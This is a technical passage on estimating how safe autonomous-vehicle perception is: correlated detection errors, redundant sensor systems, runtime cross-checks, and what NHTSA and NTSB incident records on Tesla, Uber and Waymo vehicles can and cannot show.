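One way to handle unknown dependence is to calculate both extremes. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) considers a vehicle that drives at constant speed and brakes fully once the estimated distance D to an obstacle falls below a limit c. The perception system produces k more estimates while there is still time to brake, and the vehicle crashes only if all of them are above c.

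To argue that the vehicle is safe, they assume the worst dependence, in which all the estimates are wrong together:

P(crash at an obstacle) ≤ min over j of P(D_j > c)

To argue that it is unsafe, they assume independence, and allow one extra estimate in the vehicle's favour:

P(crash at an obstacle) ≥ [min over j of P(D_j > c)]^(k+1)

If k is 10 and each estimate is wrong 0.1% of the time, the crash probability is between 10⁻³³ and 10⁻³. The upper limit can still be useful, because with less than one obstacle per 100 km it gives less than one collision per 100,000 km. For a stricter target of one collision per million km, about 16,000 test samples and 26,500 km of road data could be enough, if the true obstacle rate and error rate are each half the limit to be proven.

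The worst-case assumption is realistic when a camera sits at the wrong height and the detector places every car too far away, because the estimates are then wrong together. But the method can't prove a crash probability below the error rate of the best single frame, so if a detector misses 5% of cars at every distance, proving a probability below 5% would take some other argument. The example also treats false boxes as harmless, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

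Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, calculate the mean time between failures, the average driving time between two collisions. They multiply the rate of each type of perception error by the share of time in which it would cause a collision:

λ = λ_missed × p_missed + λ_false × p_false

The mean time between failures is 1/λ. Here, "missed" means any error that makes a situation look safer than it is, and "false" means any error that makes it look more dangerous.

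The paper's worked example covers only missed cars on motorways. In drone recordings of German motorways, drivers spent 19.9% of the time in situations where missing the car ahead would be dangerous. In 1.4 hours of other recordings, PointPillars had three severe misses spanning 17 frames. That is 12.1 missed frames per hour (the paper prints "per second"), and the paper's model gives one severe collision every 0.4 hours.

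Oboril and colleagues point out that this calculation treats every frame as a new situation. Counting the three misses as three events instead gives one collision every 2.3 hours. Neither figure accounts for how long a miss must last before it causes harm.

The model also assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. In this example, this can understate the collision rate by at most a factor of five, because dangerous situations make up a fifth of the time. For a situation that arises in one second out of a thousand, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, the factor could be as high as 1,000.

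Salay and colleagues offer the most flexible method, a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. For each hazardous scenario, the template multiplies three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(crash | scenario and misses) × P(misses | scenario) × P(scenario)

It then splits the middle one by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or crowding:

P(misses | scenario) = Σ_j P(misses | scenario, condition j) × P(condition j | scenario)

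The calculation for low sun has the same form, with dazzled and ordinary frames as the two conditions. Misses may be independent under one condition and not under another, so the formula for calculating the probability of a harmful sequence of misses from the probability of a single miss can differ between conditions. Rain, for example, may disturb each frame separately, while a car with an unusual reflective surface stays hard to detect throughout the approach.

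In the worked example, Salay and colleagues assume that misses in different frames are independent, and find that at most 1 in 10,000 approaches to a stopped car would have 14 misses. With one approach every 500 metres at 40 km/h, that means at most one crash in about 125 hours. Crowded scenes account for 89% of this estimate, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them than elsewhere. The test contained only 67 crowded frames, which left a wide margin of error, so most of the estimated risk comes from a shortage of data.

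Salay and colleagues warn that misses are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in all later frames. If the detector misses one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 approaches to about 1 in 900. The measured miss rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 1.5-point margin they allow for sampling error.

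### The case for two independent sensor systems

Testing a complete vehicle until its crash rate is certain would take too long. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from about one fatal accident per million hours of human driving and ask for a vehicle 1,000 times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one fatality per 10⁹ hours takes on the order of 10⁹ hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph.

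The paper is best known for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for careful driving, but it also proposes a shortcut for testing perception. If separate sensor systems can each detect an object, a dangerous error requires more than one of them to fail. Their failures need not be perfectly independent. Two failures are one-sided c-approximately independent if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

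Fully independent failures satisfy this definition with c = 1. The definition is one-sided, limiting only how much more often than chance the failures may coincide, because coinciding less often does no harm.

If each of two systems fails with probability p in an hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is at most c × p². The table applies this bound to a target of 10⁻⁹. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's hourly failure rate is at most p takes about 3/p hours of testing without a failure.

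| c | Permitted failures of each system | Failure-free hours needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 32,000 hours | 95,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 320,000 hours | 950,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3.2 million hours | 9.5 million |

The first row agrees with the paper's figure of about 10⁵ hours of data. Testing the combined system directly would take 3 billion hours at the same confidence, so the shortcut would save a great deal of testing even at c = 10,000. It also lets engineers replay recorded data after each software update instead of driving the distance again.

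Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, makes a similar case for Intel, which had a commercial interest in the technology. One system uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each must be able to drive the vehicle safely. If each fails once in 10⁴ hours, Weast calculates that both fail together once in 10⁸ hours, which exceeds the goal of 10⁷. A hundred test vehicles could demonstrate the single rates within months. (The paper puts direct testing for the 10⁷-hour goal at 30 billion miles, but 10⁷ hours at 30 mph is 300 million.)

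The physical argument for independence is good where the sensors fail for different reasons. Mud on a camera lens doesn't affect the radar, and a metal plate that causes radar errors doesn't affect the camera. Vaicenavicius and colleagues add that lighting determines a camera's signal but should not change a lidar's. They expect the remaining noise in these two sensors to be nearly independent once the weather and the scene are fixed.

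But a small share of failures with a common cause can cancel most of the benefit. If 1% of each system's failures come from something that disables both, such as heavy snow, the two fail together once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million, and the vehicle misses Weast's goal by a factor of ten.

### How independent the failures really are

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, express the same difficulty through the correlation ρ between two systems' failures. If both fail with a small probability p, then

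P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p²

This corresponds to c ≈ 1 + ρ/p. At p = 10⁻⁴, a correlation of only 0.01 makes c about 100, and c grows as the systems improve. In the most favourable scenario that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two networks with independent errors would reduce that to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises the requirement to 37 billion.

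They then measured the correlation between the errors of small image classifiers. The first two rows below compare pairs of networks given the same image, and the last gives the average over all pairs among five networks.

| Networks | Task | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | Handwritten letters / small photos | 0.71 / 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate training data | Handwritten letters / small photos | 0.57–0.58 / 0.65–0.66 |
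| Each trained on a different view of the object | Handwritten digits in 3D | About 0.25 |

Changing the network's architecture or its random starting values made almost no difference. Training the networks to make different errors helped a little, but pushing the correlation between two networks below 0.3 cut their average accuracy on letters from 91% to 72%.

The networks shared almost all of their most confident errors. The correlation between their errors was 0.99 to 1 on the eighth of images where they were most certain, and 0.23 to 0.45 on the eighth where they were least certain. A second network that only raises an alarm when it disagrees with the first would therefore rarely catch a confident error. Mislabelled images could explain part of the high correlation, since two networks that both recognise such an image correctly would both be counted as wrong.

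These results weaken the case for a second network on the same camera images more than they weaken the case for radar or lidar. The classifiers made errors on roughly 10% to 35% of images, and a correlation measured at such high error rates is weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 hours. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the findings do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Still, the classifiers' errors were not independent even when they used different views of the same object. At a correlation of 0.25, a second system would reduce the failure rate only by a factor of four, however good each system is.

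*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a taxonomy by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), sorts faults into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, the last of which arise when several causes interact. Some of the causes it lists affect more than one type of sensor. Rain, snow, airborne dust and dirt on the sensor's window affect cameras, lidar and radar. Fog affects cameras and lidar, and a loose mounting can tilt either.

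A shared cause does not always produce the same error. Rain can lower the contrast of a camera image while adding false points to a lidar scan, and a tilt that badly distorts a camera's distance estimates hardly changes lidar's. The taxonomy shows where errors may not be independent, but it can't be used to estimate how dependent they are because it doesn't include how often two sensors miss the same car.

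Independence is a reasonable starting assumption for same-ray duplicates and distance errors from camera tilt, because both come from a camera's inability to measure distance. It is a poor assumption for heavy snow, objects hidden from every sensor, and faults in a clock or computer that the systems share. A safety case is therefore more convincing if it claims independence for particular causes of failure rather than for whole sensor systems.

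### Fewer missed cars, more false ones

The independence argument is mostly about missed objects. What happens to false boxes depends on how the vehicle combines the systems. Suppose each system independently misses a given car in 1% of frames and reports a false car in 1% of frames:

| The planner receives a car if | Real car missing | False car passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two systems reports it | 0.01% | 2% |
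| Both of two systems report it | 2% | At most 0.01% |
| At least two of three systems report it | 0.03% | At most 0.03% |

The two-system argument uses the first rule, which passes on every duplicate from the camera. Weast accepts this because needless braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but many drivers follow more closely. The third rule reduces both kinds of error but needs a third system that is good enough to outvote a camera.

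### Checking detections while driving

A runtime monitor checks detections while the vehicle is driving. The simplest kind compares each camera box with a second source. The table lists what we would expect, based on the geometry and on how each source works.

| Camera error | Lidar | Radar | Second network on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in front of a visible car | Caught: laser pulses pass through it and hit the car | Often caught: no echo at that distance | Caught only if it places no copy there |
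| Copy behind a car | Rarely caught: the car blocks the laser | Uncertain: weak or missing echoes prove little | Caught only if it places no copy there |
| One object under two classes | Not caught: both boxes contain laser points | Not caught | Sometimes caught |
| All cars too near or too far | Caught | Caught | Probably missed if tilt is the cause |
| Parked row turned the same way | Often caught at short range, from the cars' outlines | Not caught | Perhaps caught, if it learned from other data |
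| Several cars lost in low sun | Mostly caught | Mostly caught | Probably missed |

A monitor that deletes every box without laser points would also delete real cars, such as one whose dark paint absorbs the laser light. A safer monitor deletes a box only when most of the laser pulses aimed at it return from a surface farther away. This rule deletes the copy of the stopped car at 24 metres, because the pulses return from the real car at 30 metres. A dark car returns no pulses, so its box stays. The copy at 37 metres also stays, because the stopped car blocks the pulses before they reach that distance.

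Shared distance errors are easier to find by comparing several cars at once. Suppose the difference between camera and radar distances for a single car has a standard deviation of 5%. An 8% difference on one car would not be unusual. But if the differences for five cars are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only 2.2%, so an average difference of 8% is 3.6 standard deviations from zero. The monitor can then correct the camera's distances or increase the gap to the car ahead. To look for tilt, it should compare differences in 1/distance instead of percentage differences.

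A second camera is more useful than a second network. With two cameras 0.3 metres apart and the focal length of the nuScenes front camera, the stopped car's position differs by 12.7 pixels between the two images. For an object 24 metres away, the difference would be 15.8 pixels. This difference gives a direct measure of distance, so it can reveal a copy, and it doesn't depend on the cameras' tilt or height above the road. A second camera offers little protection against low sun or heavy rain, which can blind both cameras.

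Some monitors use no second sensor. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn readable rules for when a perception system makes errors, based on weather, road type, time of day and measures such as image contrast. A monitor uses these rules to warn the vehicle when conditions make perception unreliable. It could recognise glare from low sun, which may cause the detector to miss several cars at once, but it doesn't identify which box is wrong. It would also give no warning on a clear daytime street where the detector reports the same car twice.

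A monitor must also give the vehicle a sensible way to respond when the sources disagree. If the doubtful detection is a car far ahead, the vehicle can brake at 1 m/s² for half a second, which slows it by only 0.5 m/s and allows time for several more frames. If the detection is a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, the vehicle doesn't have time to wait for more frames.

### Evidence for an independence claim

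Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving two systems rarely fail together takes about as much data as testing the combined system. To show with 95% confidence that the second system fails in at most a share s of the cases where the first one fails, an evaluator needs about 3/s failures of the first system, with no joint failure among them. The table illustrates this for a first system that fails once in 10,000 hours.

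| Share of failures that are joint | Failures of the first system needed | Driving needed | Time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 30 | 300,000 hours | At least 10⁵ hours |
| At most 1% | 300 | 3 million hours | At least 10⁶ hours |
| At most 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 million hours | At least 10⁷ hours |

Demonstrating Weast's goal of 10⁷ hours directly would also take 30 million failure-free hours, so counting joint failures does not reduce the testing needed. Reducing it requires physical reasons why the systems fail differently, and data that test those reasons.

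The evaluator needs recordings of both systems' output before fusion, from the same drives and at the thresholds used on the road. For every missed car, duplicate and large distance error in one system, the evaluator records whether the other system had an error on the same object at the same time. The evaluator should count errors as events with a duration, not as individual frames, because 300 missed frames during one sunset are a single case.

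The true positions should come from a source that neither system uses. Public datasets are poorly suited to this. For example, nuScenes keeps a labelled object only if at least one lidar or radar point hit it, so objects that all the sensors missed are not counted.

The recordings also have to cover the conditions that could affect both systems, with an estimate of how common each condition is. Fault injection can fill some gaps in the recordings. The toolkit that accompanies the taxonomy of Possenti and colleagues has 94 fault routines for cameras, lidar and radar, with four levels of severity. But when simulating rain, for example, the user chooses how severe it is for each sensor, and that choice largely determines how often the simulated failures coincide. Setting the levels therefore requires some recordings of real rain.

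Because serious failures are rare, much of the evidence must come from milder ones. If the camera system loses a nearby car for a few frames about once an hour, 300 hours of driving provide about 300 cases in which to check whether the second system also lost it. The evaluator can then group these cases by length. If the second system also loses the car in 1% of the gaps that last 0.1 seconds but in 10% of those that last one second, the short gaps are a poor guide to crashes, and the safety claim should use the 10% figure.

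## Judging what road incidents show

Manufacturers rarely publish the recordings that would show which boxes a planner received before a crash. Outsiders rely on crash reports, complaints and recall notices, which mostly describe what the vehicle did. A vehicle that brakes with nothing in its path may have reacted to a duplicate detection, a nonexistent object, a wrong speed limit or a car it expected to change lanes.

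Four questions help to narrow this down:

1. **Which sensors did the vehicle have, and which were running?** Same-ray duplicates are a likely suspect only if the distances came from cameras.
2. **Did it log its object lists?** Video shows the real scene, but only a log of boxes and tracks shows what the software made of it.
3. **How long did the false or missing object persist?** A box that lasts one frame should rarely get past a tracker that waits for several.
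4. **Were other objects wrong at the same time?** The answer requires the true positions of several objects, including some that played no part in the incident.

### Teslas that brake on an empty road

In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly while using driver assistance. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints and about 416,000 cars. NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without action by the manufacturer. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents, according to the closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

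Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often on a sunny road with shadows. They saw no vehicle ahead in their lane and usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. If a following driver brakes the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by 7 to 13 metres, which is harmless at a normal motorway following distance but not at 10 metres.

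NHTSA identified no collisions. If the incidents were independent and the reports would have included any collision, the chance of a collision is at most about 1 in 8,600 per incident, with 95% confidence. But the drivers cut the braking short, so this figure doesn't apply to a driverless vehicle.

In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the change. This would be consistent with false detections that radar could have ruled out. However, complaints rose and fell with publicity, so their number is a poor measure of the error rate.

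The shadows suggest that the detector detected objects that weren't there, rather than duplicating real ones. Duplicates are still possible when the lane ahead is empty, because a nearer duplicate of a parked car or a car in the next lane can extend into the vehicle's own lane. The public documents don't include the object lists that could show which error occurred.

Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Better detection could explain the drop, but so could a longer wait before braking, which would also delay braking for real objects. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard when it closed the inquiry, but said the closure did not rule out a defect.

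### Teslas that miss the car ahead in glare or dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry after four crashes in poor visibility. All involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA is concerned that FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades its view, or warns the driver too late.

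Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A vehicle that was never detected suggests a fault in the detector, while one that was lost may also mean that the tracker dropped it too soon. The public summary doesn't separate the two kinds of failure or say how long any gap in detection lasted.

Glare can hide several vehicles at once, so these crashes may well involve correlated misses, but the summary mentions only the vehicle ahead. The system that checks for poor visibility presumably uses the same cameras, so it could fail together with the detector it is supposed to monitor. According to Tesla's own analysis, an updated version of that system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

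On 2 July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla a detailed list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. For each crash it asks for:

- the software version and any visibility warnings
- vehicle logs, and video with and without annotations
- a recreation of what the driver's display showed
- a drawing of the planned path with the relevant road users

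The request also covers what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. But it doesn't explicitly cover every box and score in every frame, and a drawing of the relevant road users may leave out boxes that the tracker rejected.

The engineering analysis still appeared to be open in October 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) says the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists no recall or closure. The public may not learn much from Tesla's answers, since Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained requests for redaction.

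### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The most detailed public record of a perception failure comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, but four of the cameras were not in use.

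The investigators built a timeline from a playback of the sensor data that Uber gave them. The last column below adds the steady braking that would have stopped the car in time, calculated from the speeds and distances in the final report.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still | 2.0 |
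| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still or along the next lane | 2.8 to 4.0 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 4.1 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 8.4 |

The software detected the woman early enough for moderate braking. But each time it changed her label, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it never recognized that she was crossing the road. While the label stayed the same, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. A tracker that handles each class separately could make the same mistake if a camera detector labels a bus as a truck in every other frame. After the crash, Uber changed the software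 to keep an object's history when its label changes.

The car then delayed braking because Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever it detected an emergency, so that it would not brake violently for objects that weren't there. The delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. Even after that, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

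The delay in braking probably mattered less than the loss of the woman's earlier positions. Immediate braking at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been above 30 mph. Keeping a record of where she had been a few seconds earlier could have prevented the crash.

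The human operator was meant to be the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Much of the NTSB's analysis concerns Uber's poor oversight and safety culture.

The crash provides no evidence about duplicate detections from cameras. Every label in the timeline came from radar or lidar, and the timeline gives only one label at a time, so it would not show a second box for the same person. The crash does show that extra sensors don't help if the software discards their measurements.

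### Two Waymos and one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) covers 444 vehicles, all running the faulty software.

Waymo (2024) explains that its software predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the directions of the pickup and the tow truck remained mismatched. The software had therefore detected the pickup, and the error was in predicting its motion rather than in producing duplicate boxes. Waymo does not state whether the software also got the heading of the pickup's box wrong.

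The case shows how a whole fleet can share an error. The second vehicle had the same software as the first and met the same unusual object, so the two collisions were not independent. They should count as one encounter in an estimate of how often vehicles meet such an object, but as two collisions in an estimate of harm. Waymo began updating the fleet nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024, and each vehicle could have made the same mistake until it was updated.

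### Newer cases

Several recalls and inquiries from 2025 and 2026 concern errors that recur across a fleet, but most seem to involve driving decisions rather than object detection. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass stopped school buses. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of those vehicles because most of the violations happened after the recall's software fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The vehicles had initially slowed or stopped, which suggests they had detected the buses.

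Eleven days later Waymo announced two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for failing to respond properly to people directing traffic. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall that followed cases in which robotaxis passed ramp-closure signs. The traffic-direction recall, which is more relevant here, followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the vehicle's view of a police officer whose directions it was following, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The software may not have kept the officer or the instruction in memory, but the public account is too short to tell.

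The clearest recent Tesla case in which errors may have shared a cause involves a remote-driving feature. NHTSA closed its inquiry into the feature after Tesla improved obstacle detection and the recognition of blocked cameras, and reduced errors from snow and condensation, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Snow on a lens can affect the detection of every object the camera sees, but the article gives no count of such errors.

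Recent fatal crashes reveal even less about perception. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports on a left turn that killed a woman and notes that Tesla has the video. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another death, for which the public data are redacted. Knowing that driver assistance was on doesn't show whether it detected the other vehicle. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California. The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends reports that investigators had confirmed neither the use of FSD nor any problem with visibility.

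### What the public record leaves open

No public record found up to early December 2026 attributes a crash to duplicate detections or to correlated errors across objects. The four main cases show why this is weak evidence that such crashes don't happen:

| Case | Sensors | Public object data | Persistence | Other objects wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, needless braking | Cameras, with radar in older cars | None | Braking for 1 to 3 s | Not reported |
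| Tesla, poor visibility | Cameras | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Uber, Tempe | Lidar, radar and cameras | Timeline for one person | Wrong paths for over 4 s | Not reported |
| Waymo, towed truck | Not listed in the recall report | None | Mismatch described as persistent | Not reported |

The last column is blank in every case, so even the Tempe record can't show whether the software made the same kind of error about several objects.

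NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. It does not cover needless braking without a crash, so it would exclude all 25,900 incidents in the first Tesla inquiry. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

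### A log that could settle the question

A useful rule would require vehicles to save a short log after every crash, and whenever the software slows the vehicle by more than 10 mph within three seconds and the driver overrides it. Driverless vehicles need a different second trigger, such as hard braking after which the supposed obstacle disappears. The log could cover the 15 seconds before the event, the period NHTSA already uses to define relevant crashes, and the 5 seconds after it.

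| What to save | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every box before filtering, with class scores, position and source sensor | Whether the detector reported one object twice |
| Every track, with its boxes, label changes and deletion | Whether the tracker kept a duplicate or dropped a real object |
| The planned path and the objects that limited it | Whether the planner reacted to the error |
| Images and any lidar or radar data | Where the real objects were |
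| Calibration, vehicle pitch and software version | Whether several errors had a common cause |

The boxes need little storage. If the detector produces 300 per frame at 80 bytes each, 20 seconds of boxes at ten frames a second take up 4.8 megabytes. Images from six cameras at 200 kilobytes each would add about 240 megabytes, which is manageable for rare events.

To test whether a suspected duplicate affected the vehicle's driving, investigators could delete it and rerun the planner. To test for a shared error, they could survey the signs and kerbs at the scene, use them to work out other vehicles' positions from the images, and compare those positions with the logged boxes. If the boxes place every car 8% too far away, for example, the crash involved a shared error.

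Investigators would also need logs from ordinary driving, because a duplicate that appears before a crash may have nothing to do with it. Suppose a duplicate appears in the lane in 12 of 40 needless-braking events (30%) but in only 20 of 1,000 uneventful stretches on similar roads (2%). That would be good evidence that duplicates contribute to the braking. If the share were 30% in both groups, duplicates would probably not be contributing to it. Vehicles should therefore also save random samples of ordinary driving, and manufacturers should report the distance driven with each software version.

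Companies will want to keep the full logs confidential. The regulator could still publish a short summary of each event, listing the sensors in use, the type of error, how long it lasted and how many other objects the detector got wrong. This would reveal little about a detector's design but would let outsiders count duplicates and shared errors across manufacturers.
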